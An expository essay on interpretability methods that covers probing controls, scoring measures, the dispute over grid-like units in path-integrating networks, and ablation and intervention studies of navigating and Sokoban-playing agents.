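A large decoder can also score well by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with decoders that had to label the part of speech of each word, such as noun or verb, from the internal vectors of a language model called ELMo. For the control task, they drew a random label for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word appeared. Nothing about grammar helps with this task, so a decoder can only memorise which label goes with which word. They defined

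selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Decoder | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three decoders are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is nearly as good at learning arbitrary labels. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear decoder's 97.2%. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which part of a network looks better. With linear decoders, ELMo's first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than its second, but the second was 5.4 points more selective.

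Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that this control task does not resemble language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, and the best a solver can do is memorise each word's label. Selectivity is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' inner workings, takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. That is too strong for a claim about a map, because an untrained network could also yield high selectivity. Hewitt and Liang offer selectivity as a complement to random baselines.

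Belinkov doubts that control tasks carry over easily from words to larger units, and floor plans illustrate the difficulty. The same words appear in training and test, but a good test uses only new houses. If researchers assigned each house a random floor plan, no decoder could predict the plans of the test houses, so selectivity would be essentially the ordinary score minus a constant.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) suggests a better adaptation. It used decoders to predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning would work when transplanted. Hidden states from early in the reasoning worked more often than later ones, so a decoder could do fairly well just by recognising the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among hidden states at the same position. All 50 decoders in the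 main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

A map experiment could control for the route instead of the position. Researchers would group walks that follow nearly the same route but bump into different things, then shuffle the floor plans within each group. A decoder that only recovers the route and draws a corridor around it would score equally well on the real and shuffled plans, so a better score on the real plans would require information about the walls.

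### How powerful the decoder should be

Hewitt and Liang recommend limiting the decoder's complexity, while Pimentel and colleagues argue for the most complex decoder available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information is present. The right choice depends on the claim being tested. A powerful decoder is appropriate for testing whether a hidden state contains the layout at all. It is less suitable for testing whether the agent has organised the layout into something like a map, because the organisation may come from the decoder.

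The decoder of Wijmans and colleagues has about 3.9 million weights in its first two layers alone, whereas the smallest decoders of Bush and colleagues have 160. But counting weights can mislead. A purely linear decoder from 3,072 numbers to 9,216 cells would need 28 million weights, yet it could combine two pieces of evidence only by adding them.

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of limiting decoders. A narrower hidden layer, less training data or a penalty on large weights made decoders more selective at some settings. Stopping training early did not, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not do so consistently. Wijmans and colleagues relied on early stopping, light dropout and a very small penalty on large weights. The test houses were new, so their decoder could not have succeeded by memorising houses, but these limits would not have prevented it from learning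 in detail what houses are like.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines a decoder's accuracy and the effort of decoding in one number. It measures how many bits it would take to send the correct labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A decoder that has to memorise a lot needs more bits, even if it is just as accurate. A map study could more simply report the score for a range of decoder sizes, from both the trained and the untrained network. If the trained network scores higher than the untrained one only with the largest decoder, the layout is probably not in a form that the agent could easily use.

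### New houses with familiar layouts

The decoder's training and test sets must contain different houses, not just different walks. If a house appears in both, the decoder can identify it and reproduce the floor plan stored in its own weights. Wijmans and colleagues met this condition, but their 5,000 test walks are not independent, because walks through the same house share its walls.

Even in new houses, the decoder can still fill gaps with what all houses have in common, such as the parallel walls of a corridor. To tell this knowledge apart from the agent's memory, researchers could score the cells that the agent walked on or bumped into separately from those it never reached. They could also use artificial buildings in which each wall is placed at random, independently of the others, so that knowledge of typical buildings would not help the decoder fill in unexplored space.

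### The agent with a depth camera

Wijmans and colleagues also tried to decode floor plans from the memory of an agent with a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in view. They could not use the memory transplant because sighted agents already take nearly the shortest path, leaving a second agent almost nothing to improve. The agent came from earlier work and had trained only in Gibson houses, so they trained and tested the decoder in Gibson houses too.

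The trained agent scored higher than the untrained control on class-balanced accuracy, which gives walkable and non-walkable cells equal weight (61.8% vs. 53.1%). The paper states that the untrained network outperformed the trained one on IoU, but it prints the scores as "40.1% vs. 42.9%", with the lower number in the untrained network's place. The 42.9% most likely belongs to the untrained network, because the researchers call their results mixed, and they would not be mixed if the trained agent had scored higher on both measures. Re-analysing the same checkpoint would settle which score belongs to which network.

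The sighted agent's IoU of 40.1% is higher than the blind agents' 32.5%, yet Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the blind agents have maps but not that the sighted one does. The controls explain this, since the untrained network reached only 12.5% in the blind experiment and scored higher in the sighted one. The two experiments used different houses, so their scores are not strictly comparable. But the untrained sighted network plausibly scored higher because a depth image shows the nearby walls, and even a network with random weights will pass some of that image on to its hidden state. A decoder that received only the last depth image would show how much of the score comes from the current view.

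The researchers write that if the sighted agent has a map, it is considerably harder to decode. They add that the agent might store something sparser, such as a graph of connected places, and rely on its camera for the details.

### How two measures can disagree

IoU and balanced accuracy can rank two decoders differently because they penalise different mistakes. For the walkable class,

IoU = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

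where a hit is a walkable cell that the decoder marks as walkable, a miss is one that it fails to mark, and a false alarm is a non-walkable cell that it marks by mistake. Balanced accuracy is the average of two percentages, the share of walkable cells that the decoder gets right and the share of non-walkable cells that it gets right.

In a floor plan with 100 cells, 40 of them walkable, a decoder that marks every cell as walkable has 40 hits and 60 false alarms, so its IoU is 40/100, or 40%. It gets all the walkable cells right and none of the others, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Another decoder finds 20 of the 40 walkable cells and has 12 false alarms. Its IoU is 20/(20 + 20 + 12), or 38.5%. It gets half of the walkable cells right and 48 of the 60 others, or 80%, so its balanced accuracy is 65%.

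| Decoder | IoU, walkable cells | IoU, average of both classes | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks everything as walkable | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| 20 hits, 12 false alarms | 38.5% | 49.2% | 65% |

The decoder that marks every cell as walkable has no information about the house, yet it wins on IoU for walkable cells. It loses badly when IoU is averaged over the two classes. A paper that reports "IoU" without specifying the version therefore omits a choice that can reverse the result.

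The untrained control in the depth-camera experiment had a balanced accuracy of 53.1%, close to the 50% that any constant guess would get. Its decoder may have been marking nearly everything as walkable, in which case its higher IoU would mean little. This is a good argument for using balanced accuracy, but it comes after the results were known, and Wijmans and colleagues had used IoU to show that the blind agents had maps.

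IoU also depends on how much of the house is walkable. Suppose the second decoder keeps the same success rates in a house where 70 of the 100 cells are walkable. It would have 35 hits, 35 misses and 6 false alarms, so its IoU would rise to 46%, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 65%. Marking every cell as walkable would give an IoU of 70%. A team that repeats the experiment in more spacious buildings could therefore report a higher IoU from a decoder that is no better.

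In the same study, decoders predicting the agent's position many steps later did worse than the shuffled control on relative error, but about as well as the control when error was measured in metres. As with past positions, relative error exaggerates mistakes on walks where the agent turns back.

### Several explanations for one result

Even with a good measure and strong controls, a result may fit more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria. They trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was true. Many different parts of this network reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own, and each part had several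 valid interpretations. The researchers also tested two different algorithms as explanations of how the network worked, and both passed perfectly.

A decoder can score well at reconstructing a map from an agent's memory either because the memory stores the floor plan or because it stores the route and the decoder adds typical rooms. Recording more walks in similar houses will make the score more precise but will not show which explanation is right. Distinguishing them requires a case where they predict different scores, such as two houses that allow the same route but have different walls.

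*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates this problem from random variation, from explanations that fit poorly, and from a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. Its example of a mismatch is reporting that a concept can be decoded as evidence that the network computes it. The paper also shows that intervening on a network does not always solve the problem. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If B is switched off, the output is still correct, so A appears to be the mechanism, but if A is switched off instead, B appears to be the mechanism. Only setting each unit to 1 while the input is 0 reveals that both affect the output. Similarly, if an agent remembers both a route and a layout, deleting the layout might leave its behaviour unchanged even if it normally uses both.

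Controls are also necessary with other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many separate features that researchers try to interpret. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights, and the features scored about as well on automated tests of interpretability as those from a trained model.

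### Choosing the test in advance

A team with two measures, three decoder sizes and four controls can produce 24 verdicts on the same agent. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven analysis choices in a related field, the search for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. It found that the evidence did not hold up across these choices, even though all of them were defensible. A team replicating a map claim therefore has to fix its measure, decoder and control before anyone sees the results.

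For IoU, that means specifying which class counts, which cells the score covers, and how confident the decoder must be to mark a cell as walkable. The trained and untrained networks should each get their own decoder, with the same design and tuning effort. The team should also decide how many untrained networks to use and what lead over them would support the claim. If the team required a lead of five points, the blind agents would pass easily on IoU. The depth-camera agent would fail on IoU but pass on balanced accuracy, where it led by 8.7 points.

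## The dispute over grid-like units

Decoders draw on the whole hidden state at once, but some researchers instead examine a network's units one at a time, as neuroscientists do with neurons, and look for units that respond to places the way certain brain cells do. Several teams trained networks to track their own position, found units that resembled the brain's grid cells, and concluded that the task had produced them. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested that conclusion by training more than 11,000 networks. Hardly any of the networks in this dispute learned from reward, so the dispute provides little direct evidence about reinforcement learning agents. But it includes an unusually thorough test by outside researchers of a claim about emergent representations, and it shows that researchers can replicate a result and still find that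 it doesn't support the original claim.

A place cell in the hippocampus fires in one or a few places, but a grid cell in the neighbouring medial entorhinal cortex fires in many, which form a triangular pattern across the floor. Each firing place has six nearest neighbours at equal distances, so researchers call the pattern hexagonal. Grid cells come in groups called modules, within which cells share the same spacing and orientation but have patterns shifted relative to each other. The spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next.

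Neuroscientists link grid cells to path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. The blind agents in the study by Wijmans and colleagues did not have to do this.

### Labelling a unit as grid-like

To see what a unit responds to, researchers let the trained network follow a long path around a simulated arena. They divide the floor into small squares and average the unit's activity in each one. The resulting rate map shows where the unit is active.

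They then correlate the rate map with shifted copies of itself. For a grid cell, this gives a central peak with a ring of six others around it. The ring matches itself when rotated by 60 or 120 degrees, but at 30, 90 or 150 degrees the peaks land in the gaps. The grid score measures the difference:

grid score = (c60 + c120)/2 − (c30 + c90 + c150)/3

Here c60 is the correlation between the ring and a copy of itself rotated by 60 degrees, and so on. If the correlations are 0.9 at 60 and 120 degrees and −0.3 at the other angles, the score is 1.2. A similar score based on 90-degree rotation detects square grids.

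The grid score depends on symmetry, and a rate map can be symmetrical without repeating, so a single triangular patch of activity can score highly. Neuroscientists have used thresholds of about 0.3 to 0.35 for neurons, and researchers who study artificial networks adopted similar ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found in an August 2022 preprint that these are far too low for artificial units, since some with scores as high as 1.3 look nothing like grid cells. They chose 0.8 as a compromise "after internal disagreement", although they say few units just above that threshold are real grid cells.

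A better safeguard is to compare the units' scores with those of random noise. When researchers blur noise into smooth blobs, some are spaced evenly enough to earn a fairly high score. A network's units therefore count as evidence of grids only if they score higher than the blurred noise, just as a floor plan decoded from a trained network has to be better than one decoded from an untrained network.

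The reported sizes of the floor squares did not match the code. The preprint lists three earlier papers that describe squares of about 7, 2 and 5 centimetres, but the code for all three divided the arena into 20 by 20 squares, which would be 11 centimetres wide in the standard arena. The discrepancy turned out to be harmless because changing the number of squares had little effect on the scores.

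### The original claims

*Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks to perform spatial localization* (Cueva and Wei, 2018) trained recurrent networks to convert a sequence of velocities into the corresponding x and y coordinates. Some units developed grid-like rate maps, though often with square grids, and others responded in parallel bands across the arena.

In the same year, Banino and colleagues published *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* in *Nature*. They built a path-integration network, an LSTM followed by another layer of units. They trained it by supervised learning, in which an algorithm compares the network's output with a correct answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The correct answers were the activities of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. The grid-like units appeared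 in the layer after the LSTM. The researchers then built a navigating agent in which a second network, trained by reward instead, received that layer's activity as an input.

The reward-trained part therefore received a grid-like code that supervised learning had already produced. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026), a review of theories of why grid cells exist, describes the whole system as a large reinforcement learning model, which makes the role of supervised learning easy to miss.

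Edvard Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering grid cells, called it striking that a computer model from "a totally different perspective" had arrived at the pattern known from biology, according to The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells in the Brain*. The result is surprising only if the pattern was not built into the model.

In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues argued that the hexagonal patterns reported by Banino and colleagues were indistinguishable from blurred noise. But they found clearer grids in their own networks and offered a mathematical explanation for them. Their later paper in *Neuron*, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2022), states in its highlights that recurrent networks "trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid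 cells". Non-negative firing means that a unit's activity, like a neuron's firing rate, cannot fall below zero.

### Why the training target matters

All these path-integration networks need a target, the correct output at each step. The target can be coordinates or the activity of simulated place cells, which depends on the distance from each cell's own centre in the arena. In the simplest version, activity falls off with distance along a bell curve (a Gaussian). In a centre-surround version, each cell is active near its centre and suppressed below its resting level in a ring around it.

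The theory of Sorscher and colleagues explains why this choice matters. Suppose Σ(x, x′) measures how similar the target activities are at places x and x′, and g is the rate map of one unit. Under some simplifying assumptions, training changes the rate map according to

dg/dt = Σg − λg

where λ is a constant that keeps the activity from growing without limit. If the similarity between two places depends only on how far apart they are, the natural solutions are waves across the floor. Each wave grows at a rate set by how strongly its wavelength is present in the targets, so the strongest one wins.

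With Gaussian targets, the strongest wave has an infinite wavelength, which means activity is uniform. With centre-surround targets, the strongest wave has a definite wavelength, and waves of that length are equally strong in every direction. Requiring activity to be non-negative then favours combinations of three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a hexagonal grid.

Velocity does not appear in this equation. The equation describes how a network learns to reproduce a given set of targets, whether or not the network has to track its own movement. Sorscher and colleagues demonstrated this themselves by training an autoencoder, a network that learns only to reproduce its input, on these targets. It developed grids without any velocity signal.

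### More than 11,000 networks

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how often grids appear when the task stays the same but other choices vary. Each network received its starting position in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, then a sequence of velocities, and learned by supervised training to output its position. The team used four types of recurrent network, including LSTMs, and varied the activation function, training algorithm, starting weights and seed. They also varied the penalty on large weights and the amount of dropout, and used five kinds of target. For place-cell targets, they also varied the width and shape of the cells' activity.

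The researchers could not test every combination, so they concentrated on settings close to those known to produce grids. They used a generous criterion for grid cells, counting a network as possibly having them if even one hidden unit scored above 0.8. To count as having learned path integration, a network had to locate itself to within 10 centimetres.

Most of the networks learned path integration, but few had any unit above the threshold. The paper's text gives these shares only in words, such as "almost always" and "almost never". An overall percentage would be hard to interpret because it depends on which settings the researchers included. The settings listed in the preprint for x and y coordinates alone allow 3,456 combinations, and coordinates never produced grids. Excluding those runs would raise the overall share of networks with grids but would not change how grids arise.

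The results for each target are more informative:

| Target | Learned path integration? | Grid-like units? |
|---|---|---|
| x and y coordinates | Mostly | No |
| Polar coordinates (distance and direction) | Mostly | No |
| Gaussian place cells | Mostly | No |
| Centre-surround, difference of Gaussians | Mostly | Very rarely |
| Centre-surround, difference of softmaxes | Mostly | Yes, at suitable settings |
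| Difference of softmaxes with varied widths and several active places per cell | Yes | No |

The networks in the last row had targets more like real place cells, which vary in width and often respond in several places. They tracked position as accurately as the others, but their grids disappeared.

When grids did appear, their spacing increased with the width of the target cells, so the programmer effectively chose the spacing by setting that width. Almost every network developed only one spacing, whereas animals have several. These networks therefore cannot predict the spacing of grid cells in an animal.

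### A formula that differed from the code

The two centre-surround targets in the table differ in a detail that Schaeffer and colleagues found only by inspecting the code. According to them, the earlier papers described the activity of a target place cell as

exp(−d²/2σ_E²) − exp(−d²/2σ_I²)

where d is the distance from the cell's centre, σ_E is the width of the active centre and σ_I, which is larger, is the width of the surround. The code used a different formula:

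softmax(−d²/2σ_E²) − softmax(−d²/2σ_I²)

A softmax takes the exponentials and divides each by their total over all the place cells, so that the results add up to 1.

The printed formula does not describe a place cell. At the cell's centre both terms equal 1, so the activity is zero. Just outside it the second term is larger, so the activity is negative. The code instead divides each term by its total over all the cells. The narrow term has the smaller total, so it ends up taller. With a surround twice as wide as the centre, it is about four times as tall, away from the walls. This gives a peak at the centre with a trough around it. The division also gives the two terms equal totals, so they cancel when summed over all the cells, which removes the uniform component that would otherwise dominate.

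When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the printed formula, no grids appeared. They then kept the difference of Gaussians but varied the relative heights of its two terms within the range where the theory predicts grids. Only one of 1,086 runs had higher grid scores than the softmax version. In that run, the narrow term was about 3.6 times as tall as the wide one, close to the ratio the softmax produces. Two other runs with the same settings but different seeds failed.

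A team that retrained the networks with the original code would therefore have found grid-like units, while a team that rebuilt the networks from the papers would not.

### The reply and the rejoinder

In November 2022, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that the new results were entirely consistent with their theory. They argued that the theory correctly predicts both when hexagonal grids emerge robustly and when they do not emerge. On this view, thousands of networks without grids are weak evidence against the theory if most of them were trained on targets for which it already predicted no grids.

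Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that the reply confirmed their main point, because if the shape of the targets decides whether grids appear, path integration does not. They said their complaint was that researchers had chosen targets that lead to grids and then presented the grids as a natural result of the task. They did not object to fine-tuning itself, they said, since every network needs suitable settings.

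The *Neuron* paper's highlights give this complaint some support, because they attribute the grids to path integration and non-negative firing without mentioning the targets. But the short description printed with the highlights mentions a centre-surround condition, so the researchers did not hide it.

The teams also disagreed about several experimental results, including how sensitive the grids are to the width of the target cells. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the reply showed that grids were robust for widths between 11 and 13 centimetres. Their own sweep had covered 8 to 20 centimetres, and small changes within that range had made the grids disappear. Because the reply had used networks with 4,096 units instead of 1,024, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their sweep at the larger size and again found the grids to be sensitive. The two results are compatible, because grids can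 be stable between 11 and 13 centimetres and still appear and disappear elsewhere in the wider range.

The two teams also disagreed about Gaussian targets, which are easier to justify biologically because real place cells are not known to have suppressed surrounds. Sorscher's team released code that produced square grids from Gaussian targets. Schaeffer's team pointed out that this code used a more complex network, similar to Banino and colleagues', with 50% dropout in the grid-like layer. When they lowered the dropout rate, the grids vanished but the network still tracked its position. They report the same result with a lower learning rate and with a different training algorithm, although they state in an appendix caption that a high learning rate improves path integration.

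Schaeffer's team also returned to the original, simpler network and tried Gaussian widths from 5 to 50 centimetres. The units scored no better than blurred noise. The team cites independent work by Xu and colleagues (2022), whose networks developed grids from Gaussian targets only when an additional training objective made distances between hidden states match distances in space.

Finally, they challenged the theory's prediction that non-negative activity favours hexagonal grids over square ones. In their networks, making activity non-negative raised the scores for both, and square scores rose more.

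### Common ground

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the main result of the 2019 paper, so both sides accept that the original code produces grids at suitable settings. They agree that centre-surround targets matter and that the theory rules out grids for many other targets. They also agree that the original framework produces only one module, as the 2019 paper noted.

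Researchers still dispute how reliably grids appear within the range where the theory allows them, and whether Gaussian targets can produce them without extra components. The experiment that failed with two of three seeds is a problem for Sorscher's team, because the theory gives no reason for the seed to matter. However, that experiment used the difference of Gaussians, not the softmax version in the team's code.

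The teams disagree most visibly about how to describe the finding. The statement "Grids emerge in networks trained to path integrate" is true of some networks but false as a general claim about path integration. One of the 2019 theory's own demonstrations, the autoencoder, was already evidence against the general claim.

*Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), by Schaeffer's team, examined whether the targets resemble anything in the brain. It compared two of the theory's assumptions with recordings of real place cells: that individual cells have centre-surround activity, and that the similarity of the population's activity at two places depends only on the distance between them. The recordings suggested that neither is likely to be true. This weakens the theory as an account of animals, but does not affect whether the artificial networks develop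 grids.

### Predicting mouse neurons

Another kind of evidence seemed to favour the networks. *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks* (Nayebi et al., 2021) used linear regression to predict recordings from mouse neurons from the activity of trained networks. The best networks predicted these recordings almost as well as recordings from other mice did. This result is hard to reconcile with networks that have few grid cells and only one module.

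Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the networks may predict well because their activity is varied, whether or not it resembles a mouse's. They measured variety with the participation ratio,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the amount of variation along one independent direction in the network's activity. If ten directions vary equally, the ratio is 10, and if one direction accounts for nearly all the variation, it is close to 1. In five types of network, those with a higher ratio tended to predict mouse neurons better. The researchers caution that this correlation is not yet strong evidence. Still, it is a reason not to treat a good regression score as confirmation that a network has the same representation as an animal, since varied activity gives the regression more material to fit.

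### Spatial units in networks that recognise objects

Units that resemble spatial cells can also appear in networks that were not trained on a spatial task. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) gave views of a virtual room to networks designed to recognise objects in images. They found units that responded to particular places, to borders or to the direction of view. Some networks with random weights also had such units.

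They then tested whether decoding position depended on the units that looked most like spatial cells, by excluding those units and training decoders on the rest. The decoders could still recover position, so the information was spread across units that would not have been labelled as place cells.

This seriously weakens claims based on single units, because finding place-like units in a trained agent does not show that training produced them or that the agent's spatial information is concentrated in them. The objection applies especially to agents with cameras. Nearby spots usually have similar views, so a unit that responds to some feature of the view will tend to be active in one part of the room.

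The result does not apply directly to path integration, because a network that receives only velocities has to combine them over time to estimate its position, whereas these networks received visual input from the room. Excluding units from a decoder also does not show whether the network needs them, because they remain in the network. The networks did not navigate, so the experiment does not show whether place cells help an animal find its way.

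### Where the matter stands in 2026

Dorrell and Whittington, who thank members of both sides for reading drafts, are more favourable to path integration as an explanation for grid cells than Schaeffer's team. They conclude that networks robustly learn grid cells if they have to track their position and represent it accurately under biological constraints such as low, non-negative activity. They add that it is still unclear exactly which constraints are necessary, especially for standard recurrent networks.

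They also find that the path-integration task helps to align the grids. Centre-surround targets and non-negative activity can produce hexagonal patterns without path integration, but the patterns then fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other. When the networks also have to path integrate, their grids share one orientation, as grid cells in an animal's module do. The two cases look the same by grid score alone, because rotating a perfect grid does not change its score.

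Dorrell and Whittington are less concerned than Schaeffer's team about the sensitivity to settings, since a brain could simply use the settings that work. They consider the centre-surround targets a more serious problem. A reviewer whose comments *eLife* published with the review objected that Sorscher and others had tried to find out what grid cells are for while also searching for the settings that produce them. This encourages researchers to adjust a model until grids appear and then credit the task for them. Dorrell and Whittington replied that a theory that works only for certain settings is correct only within that range, and that researchers should test a range of settings and report how the results limit their claims.

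The reviewers mainly criticized the review for overstating the evidence from animals that grid cells serve path integration. Dorrell and Whittington agreed to soften this claim.

More recent models have made some progress towards producing several modules. Schaeffer's team obtained them in networks trained without place-cell targets, using objectives that include separating the codes for different places. Kunin, Kymn and colleagues (2026), in *A group theoretic perspective on path integration*, report that hidden units in their networks abruptly form modules during training, each tied to a particular wave pattern. They present this as a route towards a general theory of grid cells.

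According to Dorrell and Whittington, two teams found that standard recurrent networks can path integrate without their grid-like units, and that units with band-like rate maps appear to perform the integration. If so, some of the most brain-like units in these networks are not needed for the task that supposedly produced them.

### Repeating a result and testing its explanation

Rerunning the original code will keep producing grids whether the targets or path integration cause them, because every run uses the same targets. A sweep over settings can test the explanation by keeping the task fixed and varying details that should not matter if the explanation is right.

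Networks that path integrate well without grids are evidence against the claim that grids emerge generically from the task, but not against the claim that they can emerge. Only networks with centre-surround targets can test a claim restricted to those targets, so most of the 11,000 networks have no bearing on it. As with a decoding test, a team running a sweep should fix the range of settings in advance, because it could otherwise fill the sweep with settings in which no one expected the effect.

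Reward played a small part in all this:

| Network | What it learned from | Part trained by reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cueva and Wei | Correct coordinates | None |
| Banino and colleagues, path-integration network | Correct place-cell and head-direction activity | None |
| Banino and colleagues, navigating agent | Reward, with the grid-like layer's activity as an input | The network that chose actions |
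| Sorscher and colleagues | Correct place-cell activity | None |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Correct position in five formats | None |
| Luo, Mok and Love | Object recognition, or no training | None |

None of these studies shows that reward alone produces grid-like units. To test that, researchers would have to train an agent only by reward, with raw movements as input and no position signal or place-cell targets. They would then have to compare its units with blurred noise and with the units of an untrained network.

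The blind agents had no place-cell targets either, so such targets could not have built a map into them the way centre-surround targets built in grids. But the agents received exact coordinates at every step and trained in houses with regular layouts, and these choices could have had a similar effect. A sweep to test the map claim would vary them, for example by adding error to the coordinates or replacing them with raw movements, while still requiring the agents to navigate well. Training 11,000 such agents would take far too much computation, so researchers would have to pick the few settings where a map seems least likely to form.

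## Ablation and intervention as tests of use

Researchers compute decoding scores and grid scores without altering the network. To test whether the agent uses the representations they find, they need an ablation, which removes content from the hidden state, or an intervention, which writes content into it. Bush and colleagues used interventions in an unusually thorough study of the agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. The agent learned from reward alone and appears to hold a plan in its hidden state.

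### Removing content

The simplest ablation sets some units, or the whole memory, to zero. But if a unit normally stays between 0.8 and 0.9, the rest of the network has never received a zero from it, and the agent may fail for that reason alone. Replacing the unit's value with its average over many walks avoids this problem, because it removes only the variation between walks, which is the part that could carry information about a particular house.

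Replacing units with their averages can also create a combination of values that never occurs in the network. For example, one unit might be 1 and another 0 when there is a wall on the left, and the reverse when the wall is on the right. Averaging sets both to 0.5. In resampling, researchers instead copy both values from another run, so the network has produced that pair itself, although the pair may not fit the rest of the current state.

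Amnesic probing removes a decoded direction instead of whole units. Researchers train a linear decoder to predict a property from the hidden state h, and take the direction w (scaled to length 1) along which the decoder reads it. They then calculate

h′ = h − (w·h)w

This removes the component of the hidden state along w and leaves the rest unchanged. A new decoder can often find the same property along another direction, so researchers repeat the procedure until no linear decoder does better than guessing. Elazar and colleagues used this method to erase grammatical properties from a language model.

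Removing directions from the hidden state would be hard to apply to a complete floor plan. The maps decoded from the blind agents have 9,216 cells, but the hidden state has only 3,072 dimensions, so removing a direction for each cell could erase the entire memory. A more practical target would be a single property, such as whether there is a wall within a metre on the agent's left. Researchers should also remove the same number of random directions, to see how much harm the removal does regardless of what the directions encode.

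### Writing content in

In activation patching, researchers copy part of a network's internal activity from one run into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers save one component's activity from that run and substitute it for the same component's activity when the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component is probably important for recalling where landmarks are. The transplant of a blind agent's memory resembles this, except that the receiving agent had been trained to read the memory.

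Researchers can also steer a network by adding a direction to its hidden state:

h′ = h + αw

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. A large α can push the hidden state far outside its usual range, whereas patched values come from a real run.

| Experiment | If the behaviour changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing or averaging units | The agent needs something in those units, or the change disrupted the network | The agent can do without those units in this task |
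| Removing a decoded direction | The agent needs the property, or something else stored along the same direction | The agent can do without the property in that form |
| Copying in activity from another run | The copied part can affect this choice | The part does not matter here, or other parts outweigh it |
| Adding a direction | The network can respond to that direction | The direction is unused or the push was too weak |

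A change in behaviour is better evidence that an agent uses a representation if the change matches the content that researchers removed or added. If they add a nonexistent wall to an agent's internal map and the agent walks around it, the agent has responded to that content, whereas an agent that merely gets lost may have been damaged by the edit. Similarly, if an ablation removes only a blind agent's record of the layout, the agent should still be able to cross an empty room.

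### A plan for pushing boxes

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues investigated whether a model-free agent, which is given no explicit model of how its moves would change the board, plans when it plays Sokoban. By planning, they mean forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating their predicted consequences and choosing moves accordingly. The agent sees the whole board, so it does not need to remember a map.

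Its network has three stacked ConvLSTM layers, which are LSTMs with a hidden state arranged as a grid. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move. The agent trained for 250 million steps, with a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for completing the level, and −0.01 for each step. After training, it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen. It solved more of the harder levels when the researchers made it wait a few steps before moving, as one would expect if it used the time to plan.

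The researchers trained linear decoders to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each decoder chooses among five answers, the four directions and "never", and the agent's later moves determine which is correct. The smallest decoders read the 32 numbers for one square, so they have 160 weights (32 × 5).

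They scored the decoders by macro F1, which rewards a decoder both for finding the cases of each answer and for avoiding false alarms, and then averages over the answers. This prevents the very common answer "never" from dominating the score. Averaging the published figures for each answer gives:

| Decoder reads | Agent's moves | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the second layer | 0.86 | 0.93 |
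| One square of the raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 3 by 3 squares of the second layer | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 3 by 3 squares of the raw board | 0.46 | 0.52 |

A decoder that reads one square of the raw board is a weak baseline, since an empty square reveals little about whether a box will cross it. The 3 by 3 baseline does twice as well, but still far worse than the decoders that read a single square of the hidden state. The agent has therefore already computed much of what it will do and stored the result at the corresponding squares of the hidden state.

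Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves. They trained decoders with 10,240 weights on an entire layer to predict the agent's action up to ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better than decoders that read the board. The plan seems to be organised by place rather than by time.

When the researchers drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. If a short route turned out to be impossible, a longer one often replaced it. When they added a wall in the middle of a level, the arrows shifted to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows only sometimes changed.

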